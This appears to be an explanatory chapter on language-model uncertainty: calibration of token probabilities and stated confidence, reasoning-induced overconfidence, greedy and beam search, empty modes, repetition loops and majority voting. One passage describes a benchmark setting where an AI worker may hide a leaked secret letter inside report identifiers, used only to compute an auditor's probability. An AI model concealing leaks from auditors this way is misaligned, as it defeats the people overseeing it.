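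A second reply is that uncertainty scores are meant to describe what a model believes, so a false belief is a fault in the model, not in the score. Chen, Da and colleagues accept that measuring belief is useful for research but think a safeguard has to track whether answers are true. Their objection therefore matters less to someone using token probabilities to check whether a prompt left the model undecided. If a model answers "Sydney" every time, the high probability accurately indicates that it is not undecided, even though the answer is wrong.

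## Whether a token probability is a chance of being right

A token probability of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of being right only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that 90 percent of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.9 are right, and likewise for every other probability. Many users read the number this way. An editor who uses the probabilities only to check the least probable answers first doesn't need calibration, because a ranking is enough.

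Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a probability of 0.9 each, and 72 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.18. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) averages such gaps. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and weights each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = (n₁/N) × |a₁ − c₁| + … + (n₁₀/N) × |a₁₀ − c₁₀|

N is the total number of answers, and for each bin n is the number of answers in it, a is the share that are right and c is their mean confidence. If the same model also gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.6, and 66 are right, the gap in that bin is 0.06 and the ECE is 0.12. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so the ECE doesn't show that this model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other. Researchers therefore often report overconfidence separately, as mean confidence minus accuracy, which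 here is 0.75 − 0.69, or 0.06.

A score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If a model gives each of 50 right answers a probability of 0.99 and each of 50 wrong answers 0.95, the AUROC is 1. But the mean confidence is 0.97 and only half the answers are right, so the ECE is 0.47. Conversely, a model that is right 72 percent of the time and gives every answer a probability of 0.72 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so the score is useless for finding errors.

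### What training does to calibration

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest test because the answer is a single letter, so its probability isn't split among different wordings. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that base models were fairly well calibrated on such questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse.

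In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration over the meanings of free-text answers. They put five solved examples in the prompt, sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped the answers by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was right. For example, if 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, the confidence is 0.70.

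More than 650 such experiments tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics. Each model answered in a few words, in a full sentence or after writing out its reasoning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many other combinations were not well calibrated, including assistants in all three styles and base models that wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics questions.

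Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation based on the training loss. Suppose a model's largest group is right only 60 percent of the time when its probability is 0.70. Lowering that probability to 0.60 on all such questions, and scaling up the probabilities of the other answers to match, would cut the average loss by about 0.03 bits per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They assume that training finds every such adjustment that is easy to learn, which is plausible but unproved.

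An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will be distributed across meanings. "Paris", "It's" and "The" can all begin an answer that names Paris, so making that answer less likely means changing the probability of each opening according to where it leads. This is feasible when the question asks for a capital city, but in a long calculation the model usually cannot predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps. To test this, the researchers trained a small add-on for Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's distribution over answers from the question alone. The more accurate the add-on's predictions were, the better calibrated the model was.

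Reasoning made the base models underconfident on mathematics. If a model works through a problem 50 times, its most common answer may appear in only 30 attempts, which gives a confidence of 0.60, even though such answers are almost always right.

Post-training affects calibration because it changes what training rewards. The text-prediction loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token actually comes next, but a reward for good answers is highest when all the probability is on the best answer. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The version trained further on preferences between responses was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and a version trained on example responses were better calibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that learning from preferences harms calibration more than learning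 from examples.

### Wagner and Abend's objection

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that calibration is the wrong standard for the probabilities with which a model writes its answers. Their argument has four premises:

1. Predicting text, giving the best response and estimating the chances of events are different tasks, and each has its own ideal distribution.
2. A model that answers questions is giving responses, so its ideal distribution puts all the probability on the best one.
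3. A distribution over texts matches the chances of events only if the texts report those events faithfully.
4. Asking a model to state a probability removes the conflict, because the most accurate response is then the probability itself.

They conclude that anyone who wants to know the chance of an event should ask the model to state it rather than read it from the logprobs. On this view, treating overconfident logprobs as a calibration failure is "a category error".

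The paper's main example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60 percent of the time, but people write "heads" in 80 percent of texts about such tosses because "heads" is the usual example.

| Task | Ideal probability of "heads" |
|---|---|
| Continue a text about the toss | 0.80 |
| Guess the outcome as accurately as possible | 1.00 |
| Estimate the coin's bias | 0.60 |

If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, someone who always guesses heads is right 60 percent of the time. Someone who matches the coin's distribution, guessing heads 60 percent of the time and tails 40 percent, is right only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that maximises accuracy should therefore give "heads" a probability of 1, even though it is uncertain how the coin will land.

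Some models that answer questions may not be in the guesser's position. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models spread their answers roughly in proportion to the chance of being right, whereas a guesser would concentrate on its best guess. This is probably because the text after a question in the training data usually comes from someone who knew the answer. Predicting that text requires estimating which answer is correct, as in the coin example when a witness reports the toss. Wagner and Abend allow for this case in their third premise. Their second premise fits models trained by reward much better than it fits base models.

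Even reward training does not usually move all the probability to one answer, because developers add a penalty for departing from the starting model. The standard form described earlier multiplies each response's old probability by a factor of exp(r/β), where r is the response's average reward and β is the weight of the penalty. With a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, "heads" has an average reward of 0.6 and "tails" 0.4. If the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 and β is 0.1, training raises the odds for heads from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11, which is a probability of 0.92. This probability depends on β, a training setting unrelated to the coin, and differs from both the coin's 0.6 chance of heads and the probability of 1 that would maximize the average reward.

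The condition that texts report events faithfully fails in many ordinary cases. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. The condition also fails when people hold false beliefs. If a tenth of people think the Earth is flat, a model that reproduces people's answers in proportion will say so in one conversation out of ten. The condition comes much closer to holding for well-documented facts, where most writers agree and are right. The calibration of base models on trivia is therefore compatible with the argument, but it does not carry over to every question about the world.

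### Ranking without calibration

The objection does not settle whether token probabilities rank answers usefully. Wagner and Abend point out that training a model to give the best response does not guarantee a meaningful order among the other options. But reward training with a penalty can preserve the order between questions. The table applies the same formula, with β = 0.1, to questions with two possible answers, starting from a calibrated model.

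| Chance that the top answer is right | Its probability after reward training |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | 0.992 |
| 0.80 | 0.9994 |

Every probability is now too high, but the order is the same, so the AUROC has not changed. Real training preserves the order only approximately. Differences between probabilities such as 0.992 and 0.9994 are also easy to miss, though they are clearer as logprobs.

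Assistants show this combination of useful ranking and overconfidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five assistants on four sets of questions and scored each answer by its length-normalised probability in the prompt that produced it. The scores averaged 0.73 and exceeded accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, yet the mean AUROC was 0.757.

If a model's scores rank its answers correctly, a developer can correct the numbers with labelled examples. *Isotonic regression* fits a curve that never falls from the model's scores to the share of answers that were right. For the model in the opening example, it would map 0.9 to 0.72. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found that 50 labelled examples were often enough on mathematics problems. But a curve fitted to one dataset or model often worked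 poorly on another, so the developer needs examples close to the intended use. Wagner and Abend make an exception to their position for separately trained probability estimators, and a fitted curve is a simple estimator of this kind.

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a similar but fuller defence. Dixon first adds up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning. For example, one prompt about a patient may give "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while a rewording gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for the urgent meaning is 0.60 both times. Dixon then fits a correction to these totals on separate cases. With two models, this method predicted better than the confidence figures the models printed when asked. The results were largely stable under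 paraphrase but still depended on the order of the evidence in the prompt. Dixon agrees with Wagner and Abend that the uncorrected probabilities of words are not the chances of events.

### Dice, cards and coins

Games of chance make it easy to measure whether a model that gives valid answers also gives them the correct probabilities. *Certain but not Probable?* gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten requests, such as rolling a die or picking a card, and told them to reply with only the result. A second version of each request added wording such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". The study sampled five answers per version and averaged the probabilities of the chosen results. All the answers were valid. The table gives some averages for the second version, where the correct distribution is explicit.

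| Request | Correct probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Play rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Roll a six-sided die | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.99 |

Both models answered "heads" to all ten coin requests and "4" to all ten die requests. The entropy of GPT-4.1's die roll was 0.45 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for a fair die. Explicitly asking for a random choice sometimes made the answer less predictable. For example, it lowered GPT-4.1's probability for its chosen Shakespeare play from 0.66 to 0.20, but it raised DeepSeek's probability for its chosen card from 0.6 to 0.99.

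GPT-4.1 came closest when asked for a month and day, with an average probability of 0.028 against a correct value of 0.0027. The chosen dates were about ten times too likely, though the absolute difference was small.

Five samples per version are few, and some of the DeepSeek figures are puzzling. In the first version of the die request, "4" had an average probability of 0.3, which would give five fours in a row roughly a 1-in-400 chance. The reported probabilities may therefore not describe the distribution from which the system picked its tokens. The coin results don't have this problem, and they are about as far from a fair coin as possible. A user who asked for 100 flips in separate conversations would get heads nearly every time.

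These results fit Wagner and Abend's account of responses. Every guess about a fair die is equally likely to be right, so for a model trained to give a good response, always choosing "4" is as good as any other way of guessing. But the models were asked for a roll, not a guess, so they should have spread their probabilities evenly across the six numbers. A high probability on one number is therefore an error here, and a probability of 0.17 would be correct rather than a sign of confusion. Both models could describe the correct distributions in follow-up conversations, so they contained information that their token probabilities did not reflect.

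### Confidence stated in words

Many new assistants don't expose their token probabilities, so the confidence a model states is often the only measure available. It is also the one ordinary users see. Wagner and Abend accept that models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but they regard this as a gap in knowledge or reasoning that ordinary post-training can narrow.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 to give probabilities for their answers on six sets of questions. The models stated 88 percent confidence on average and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic problems from a law-school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy ones.

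In one of the sets, models guessed how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. Michael and colleagues computed the true chance from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated a chance of 34.2 percent, when the true chance was 9.6 percent. Over the whole set, models marketed as reasoning models had a mean ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for ordinary chat models. The two groups differ in more than reasoning, but the results show that stated probabilities can be accurate when a model can work them out.

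The life-table set has a rare advantage, because most real questions come with only one observed outcome and no true probability. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, built three simulated settings in which the probability is known exactly for every case: peer review, loan defaults and an audit for leaked secrets. In the audit, an AI worker gives each report a random 16-letter identifier and may have hidden a secret letter at a fixed position in it. The auditor starts from even odds and knows only that the secret letter is between a and h. If the letter at that position is also in this range, the probability of a leak can be worked out as follows:

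- If the worker leaked the secret, the letter is certain to be in the range.
- If the worker did not, the letter is in the range with a chance of 8/26.
- The probability of a leak is therefore 1 / (1 + 8/26), or 0.765.

The models received short written descriptions of such cases, along with 25 earlier cases and their outcomes, but not the underlying rules. Dai and colleagues scored each stated probability by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one, where zero is a perfect match. Of the 16 models, GPT-5.6 Terra did best on peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best on the other two settings.

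More evidence did not always help. On peer review, GPT-5.6 Luna's divergence rose from 0.199 with no earlier cases to 0.411 with 50, though the effect varied considerably between runs and settings. Based on the entropies that Dai and colleagues report, stating the overall acceptance rate of 24.1 percent every time would score about 0.36, so Luna's probabilities with 50 examples were worse than a constant. Asking for a probability may remove the conflict between tasks, but the model still has to estimate the probability well. The benchmark scores only stated probabilities, so it does not show whether logprobs would have done better.

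Kim and Kang compared the probability an assistant states with its token score for the same answer. They asked each assistant for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then computed the guess's token score twice, once in the original prompt and once after a bare question without the request for a guess or a probability.

| Score | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
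| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Token score, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |

Token scores were better calibrated on average than stated confidence with both prompts, but they ranked answers better only with the original prompt. The mean token score was 0.73 with the original prompt and 0.15 with the bare question, so the similar ECEs reflect overconfidence in the first case and underconfidence in the second. An assistant would often begin its reply to a bare question with a full sentence, which probably explains why a short answer was so improbable. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess removed most of the difference in ranking.

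This sensitivity to the prompt helps explain why earlier comparisons disagreed. Tian and colleagues (2023), whom Wagner and Abend cite in support of stated confidence, found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities, while others found the opposite. Kim and Kang show that changing only the prompt can reverse the result for the same answers. They also found that stated confidence barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one when the researchers supplied both.

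Calibration also depends on the language of the question. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions in English and in African languages. Stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated in English. In the African languages, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. Stated confidence also ranked answers less well than token probabilities did, both in English and in the African languages.

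In one study of translation, calibration depended heavily on how the model was asked for its confidence. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) had Llama 3 70B and Aya 23 rate their confidence in individual words of their own translations, which human annotators had checked for errors. Llama's mean ECE was 0.24 when it gave a number from 0 to 1, and 0.09 when it chose one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain", which the researchers converted to numbers. Token probability had an ECE of 0.10 and rescaled entropy 0.05. However, all the methods were poor at finding the wrong words and rated many correct words too low. For token probability, one likely cause is that a sentence can often be translated well in several ways.

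Marashian and colleagues found little or no correlation between stated and token-based confidence, so one cannot simply replace the other. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar separation in the network's internal vectors, where one direction carried well-calibrated information about whether an answer was right and a nearly perpendicular direction governed the confidence that the model stated. A model can contain useful information about its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect. In an extreme case reported in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated nearly maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they were right.

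Training can improve this, as Wagner and Abend predict. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence after reasoning, rewarding justified confidence and penalizing confident errors. The number of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell by more than 90%, and accuracy did not fall.

### Answer tokens after written-out reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of its answer token is often close to one, even if the answer is wrong. The overall probability of an answer depends on all the reasoning texts that the model might have written:

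P(answer | question) = sum over reasoning texts of P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

The probability of the answer token is conditional on the reasoning the model has already written, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which reasoning the model would write. Suppose 60 percent of a model's reasoning texts end with "so the total is 42" and 40 percent with "so the total is 48". The model then copies that total into its answer with a probability of 0.99 and writes the other total with a probability of 0.01. The copied total has a probability of 0.99 in either case, but the model's overall probability of answering 42 is only 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.01, or about 0.60.

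Ma and colleagues studied this with five open models on three sets of mathematics word problems. The probabilities of the answer tokens were especially overconfident. Averaging the probabilities of all tokens, including the reasoning, gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) for every combination of model and dataset, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. No single token revealed much about whether a solution was right, but small differences between right and wrong solutions added up over the whole text.

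*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) computed confidence from token logprobs at successive reasoning steps and found that calibration got worse as the reasoning went on. The confidence scores were above 0.8 whether or not the final answer was right. The study judged every step by the final answer, which is a questionable standard for early steps, but this cannot explain the overconfidence near the end.

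According to *CALIBER* (2026), a model's confidence before reasoning should be the chance that it will solve the problem, and its confidence afterwards should be the chance that the answer it reached is right. If 42 is correct in the example, a calibrated model would state 0.60 before reasoning. Afterwards, it would ideally state a high number for the sound reasoning that led to 42 and a low one for the faulty reasoning that led to 48. The answer token's 0.99 estimates neither chance, because it mainly measures whether the answer agrees with the text before it.

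Stated confidence can rise during reasoning for a similar reason. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) models a system that commits to an answer at the start. Each later token is conditional on that answer and tends to support it, so confidence grows as the supporting text accumulates, but the chance of being right does not change. The paper's model leaves out reasoning that goes back and corrects an earlier step, so it describes only some of what reasoning models do.

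*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found such a rise on questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. From low to high effort, the ECE increased by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for a Claude model. When every answer is wrong, the ECE equals the mean stated confidence, so the models became more confident in their wrong answers. This selection leaves out questions on which more reasoning corrected a mistake, and the result does not conflict with the good calibration of reasoning models in the life-table test.

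Sampling several complete solutions and counting the final answers captures the uncertainty in the reasoning, but it takes a lot of compute, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that these counts can be badly calibrated too. Asking the model whether its answer is true and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" takes less. Ma and colleagues added this question directly to the end of the original response. This was about as well calibrated as sending the whole exchange back in a new prompt, and required 88 percent less token processing.

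They also kept the written reasoning fixed and ran the model several times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time (*Monte Carlo dropout*). The probabilities at the answer token sometimes changed between runs even when the top answer stayed the same, which revealed uncertainty that the chosen answer did not show.

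## The likeliest token, the likeliest text and the likeliest answer

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step. But people who rerun a prompt at temperature zero usually want to know which text the model is most likely to write, or which answer it is most likely to reach. Greedy decoding can miss both, and the most likely text may not contain the most likely answer, even in a model with only four possible outputs.

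Suppose a model solves a problem in two tokens. The first token is the method, which is A with probability 0.40, B with probability 0.33 or C with probability 0.27. The second token is the answer. After A, the model answers P with probability 0.55 and R with probability 0.45. After B it always answers Q, and after C it always answers R.

| Text | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, P | 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 | P |
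| A, R | 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 | R |
| B, Q | 0.33 × 1 = 0.33 | Q |
| C, R | 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 | R |

Greedy decoding picks A and then P, a text with a probability of 0.22. The most likely text is B followed by Q, at 0.33. The most likely answer is R, because two texts lead to it and their probabilities add up to 0.45. When sampled, this model gives the greedy answer, P, least often.

Greedy decoding doesn't find the most likely text because it chooses A before A's probability splits between two answers. The most likely text doesn't give the most likely answer, R, because two methods share R's probability, just as several names shared the probability of the United States in an earlier example.

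Lowering the temperature therefore does more than remove noise. In this model it changes which answer is the most common:

| Temperature | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature never changes the ranking of tokens at a single step, but it does change their probabilities. Small changes at each step multiply and can reverse the ranking of whole answers.

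### Beam search and exact search

At each step, *beam search* keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, extends each by every possible token, and again keeps only the most probable. With a beam of one, it is the same as greedy decoding. With a beam of two, it keeps A and B in the example and drops C. It then compares "A, P" at 0.22, "A, R" at 0.18 and "B, Q" at 0.33, and returns "B, Q", the most likely text.

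Beam search can still miss the likeliest text if that text starts with improbable tokens and is dropped from the beam. Checking every text is impossible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a search that is guaranteed to find the likeliest text without checking them all. Each added token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so a partial text can only become less probable as it grows. Once the search has found one complete text, it can discard any partial text that is already less probable than that one.

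In the example, the search might follow A first, find "A, P" at 0.22 and discard "A, R" at 0.18. B has a probability of 0.33, so the search continues and finds "B, Q", still at 0.33. It can then discard C, at 0.27, without looking at what follows. Stahlberg and Byrne saved more time by running beam search first, which gave them a good complete text to compare against from the start.

Neither method would return R, however long it ran, because both compare individual texts and don't add up the probabilities of texts that share an answer.

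### When the likeliest text is empty

Stahlberg and Byrne applied exact search to a neural network trained to translate English into German. They used 2,169 sentences from news articles and measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

| Method | Missed the likeliest translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
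| Beam search, 10 texts | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most likely translation was empty. This was true of almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Greedy decoding and beam search produced decent translations only because they failed to find the most likely one, and better search made the translations worse. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, shows the same effect with wider beams. Quality peaked at a beam size of 10, then fell as translations became too short.

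Requiring a minimum length still left many translations far too short. Dividing each translation's logprob by its length corrected the length, but exact search then scored 36.4 on a subset of the sentences, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

Stahlberg and Byrne saw this as a serious failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the practice of searching for the single most likely text, the *mode*. A sentence has a vast number of acceptable translations, and the probability is divided among them. Suppose an empty translation has a probability of 0.001 and the rest is divided equally among 100,000 good ones. Each good translation then has a probability of about 0.00001, so the empty one is the most likely by a factor of about 100, even though sampling from the model produces it only once in a thousand times on average.

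Their measurements are consistent with this. They drew 1,000 samples for each sentence from systems translating between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On sentences unlike the training text, the distinct translations sampled for a sentence together accounted for only 7 to 9 percent of the probability for German and less than 1 percent for Nepali and Sinhala. For 87 percent of the sentences translated from Sinhala to English, all 1,000 samples were different. Empty translations were rare. When a sentence's 1,000 samples included any, they included 1.2 on average.

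Eikema and Aziz concluded that the mode is "essentially arbitrary" and reveals little about what the model has learned. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length and choice of words, while the output of beam search tended to be too short. But a random sample can be typical of a model and still contain more mistakes than a carefully chosen text. On METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation, single samples averaged 22.4 on the less familiar sentences, compared with 28.6 for beam search.

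Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that even a perfectly trained model's most likely output can be useless. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but a share of the training examples have one of ten bad outputs instead, such as a blank. Even if that share is only one in a trillion, each bad output is more probable than any single good abstract. For a simple sentence with only 20 good translations, the bad outputs would have to make up more than a third of the examples to have the same effect.

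They also give an example in which the mode does better than sampling. Suppose a model perfectly learns the distribution of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. Only about one in 38,000 of its samples would be free of errors. The mode would have no errors, because the correct spelling is more probable at every word, and greedy decoding would avoid them too. Choosing the most likely option thus removes many small, varied errors, but it can bring out a single error that the model repeats in the same form.

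Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most likely response of Meta's LLaMA-7B, a much larger model than the translation systems, to each of 1,000 instructions. The most likely response was empty for 70.7 percent of them. The figure was 16 percent for Alpaca and 7.7 percent for Guanaco, two assistants that other developers made by training LLaMA-7B further. When LLaMA's most likely response contained any text, the instruction was usually a request for a fact with a single answer. The assistants' empty responses were mostly to open-ended requests.

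These figures come from old models and probably overstate how often a current assistant's most likely response is empty, since post-training reduced the rate so much. The underlying argument still applies to current models. When a request has very many good responses, none of them can have much probability, and the most likely text may be odd.

Aboulalaâ reports that beam search has disappeared from conversational systems, so few users meet the problem in practice. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) describes a version for reasoning research that branches from promising partial solutions instead of writing every solution from the beginning. On AIME 2026 problems, this method needed far fewer new tokens per solution than independent sampling, but the waiting time fell by less.

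### Why greedy text repeats itself

Greedy decoding seldom stops at once, but like beam search, it is prone to repetition. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) documented the problem in GPT-2, then among the best language models. With decoding aimed at the most probable text, GPT-2's continuation of a report about stranded whales repeatedly stated that their number had increased by more than 50 percent. With beam search, its story about unicorns ended up repeating the name of one Mexican university over and over.

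A feedback loop causes the repetition. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase became more probable with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones.

Suppose a model has repeated a 20-token sentence and now gives each token of another repetition a probability of 0.95. Sampling would repeat the whole sentence only 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). Greedy decoding would repeat it every time, which makes the next repetition even more probable. Sampling can also get stuck once the probabilities are close enough to one, but it has many chances to leave the loop before then.

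Holtzman and colleagues found that token probabilities rise and fall in human writing, which includes many words that a language model gave a low probability, whereas they stay high in text produced by beam search. Always choosing the most probable token therefore produces text unlike the kind the model learned from.

Checking for low-probability tokens as a sign of confusion would miss this looping. A model stuck in a loop is plainly not making progress, but its token probabilities are high and still rising.

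### Loops in reasoning models

Better training data and larger models reduced this problem in ordinary assistants, but it returned in models that write out long reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. A response counted as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens or words at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures, and looped less as the temperature rose.

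Smaller models looped more. At low temperature, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped 76 percent of the time and one with 32 billion looped 37 percent of the time, both trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Looping was also more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to the hardest problems and 13 percent of those to the easiest.

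The researchers' main evidence about the cause comes from comparing student models with the teacher models whose solutions they learned from. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its greedy responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4 percent. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so the extra loops must come from errors in learning.

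To show how such errors could produce loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small models to find a path through an artificial network. Five paths led out from the starting point, and one was correct. The training examples took the correct path 70 percent of the time and went back to the start 30 percent of the time. If a model cannot learn to recognise the correct path, its training loss is lowest when it divides the 0.70 probability equally among the five paths, giving each 0.14. Going back still has a probability of 0.30, which makes it the most likely step, so greedy decoding chooses it repeatedly.

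Here too, several options share the probability. The model goes forward with probability 0.70 and back with probability 0.30, but the 0.70 is split among several forward steps, each less likely than going back, so greedy decoding never goes forward. In real reasoning, going back may mean restating a fact, which is easier to predict than a useful next step. On a problem about pairs of letters, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how the pairs were sorted. When QwQ-32B continued the text from just before the final loop, also with greedy decoding, it made progress.

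Loops can also arise when several next steps are about equally good. A slight error makes the model favour one of them, and it favours the same one whenever a similar choice comes up. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times.

A higher temperature helps a model leave such loops, but it doesn't fix the gaps in what the model learned. The small OpenThinker models rarely looped at high temperatures, but they still needed much longer responses than their teacher.

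Greedy decoding can also make a commercial model reason for longer. In *3DCodeBench*, Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini models write scripts that build 212 kinds of object in the 3D program Blender. Given text requests, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite used about 63,000 reasoning tokens per object at temperature zero, compared with about 4,000 at 0.7. All 212 objects cost $20.34 at temperature zero and $2.47 at 0.7. *3DCodeBench* reports a sharp increase in reasoning for the smaller Flash models in general, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned less at temperature zero than at 1.0.

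They do not report whether the extra reasoning was repetitive, but it fits the pattern Pipis and colleagues found, in which smaller models are affected most. Script quality was about the same at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0 for both Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a developer who looked only at the finished scripts would not have noticed Gemini 3 Flash's extra reasoning.

### Voting over samples

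The likeliest answer is hard to find by search but easy to estimate by sampling. *Majority voting*, which researchers also call *self-consistency*, has three steps:

1. Sample several complete responses to the same question.
2. Extract the final answer from each and ignore how the response reached it.
3. Return the most common answer.

Each answer's share of the samples estimates its total probability over all the texts that lead to it. In the example with three methods, these shares approach 0.22 for P, 0.33 for Q and 0.45 for R as the number of samples grows. A single sample gives R 45 percent of the time, while a vote over 5 samples gives R about 53 percent of the time if a random draw settles ties. This rises to about 91 percent with 100 samples and about 99.9 percent with 500. A vote needs fewer samples when the top answer has a larger lead. If one answer has a probability of 0.90, a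 handful is enough.

The samples should come from the distribution being studied. At a temperature of 0.2, P would win the same vote because it is the most likely answer at that temperature.

Voting needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. For translations and other long texts, in which every sample may be different, Eikema and Aziz used a more general method, *minimum Bayes risk decoding*. It gives each candidate text h a score based on its similarity to all S samples, y₁ to y_S:

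score(h) = (u(y₁, h) + u(y₂, h) + … + u(y_S, h)) / S

Here u is any measure of how similar two texts are, and the method picks the candidate with the highest score. An empty translation resembles almost none of the other candidates, so it scores badly even if it is the most likely text. With 30 samples per sentence, this method averaged 30.2 on METEOR for sentences like the training text, compared with 29.4 for beam search and 25.9 for a single sample. It did better than beam search in most tests of translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala, but worse between English and German.

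Depending on u, the best choice can be the likeliest text or the likeliest answer. If u is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, the best choice is the likeliest text. Aboulalaâ objects to this rule because it treats a translation that differs by one word as no better than nonsense. If u is 1 for texts that give the same answer and 0 otherwise, the best choice is the likeliest answer, and the method becomes majority voting. Greedy decoding doesn't correspond to either version of u, because it never compares complete texts.

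A vote can remove the effect of chance, but like the consistency measures described earlier, it cannot catch an error that the model usually makes.

### Good reasoning from a lower-ranked token

Greedy decoding follows only one path, so a poor first token can hide what a model can do. Wang and Zhou showed this in 2024 with models they had not prompted to reason step by step. Under greedy decoding, the models often answered at once and got the question wrong. Wang and Zhou then started from several other high-ranking first tokens and continued greedily from each. On some of these paths, the models worked through the problem before answering, and they were more often right. The final answer also tended to have a larger probability margin over the alternatives on those paths, which helped to identify them.

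*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites this work as one of many findings that the decoding method affects reasoning. It also cites a 2024 study by Renze with evidence to the contrary. Its own experiments compared how hard the same problems were for people and for models. Combining several sampled runs brought the models' reasoning effort closer to people's.

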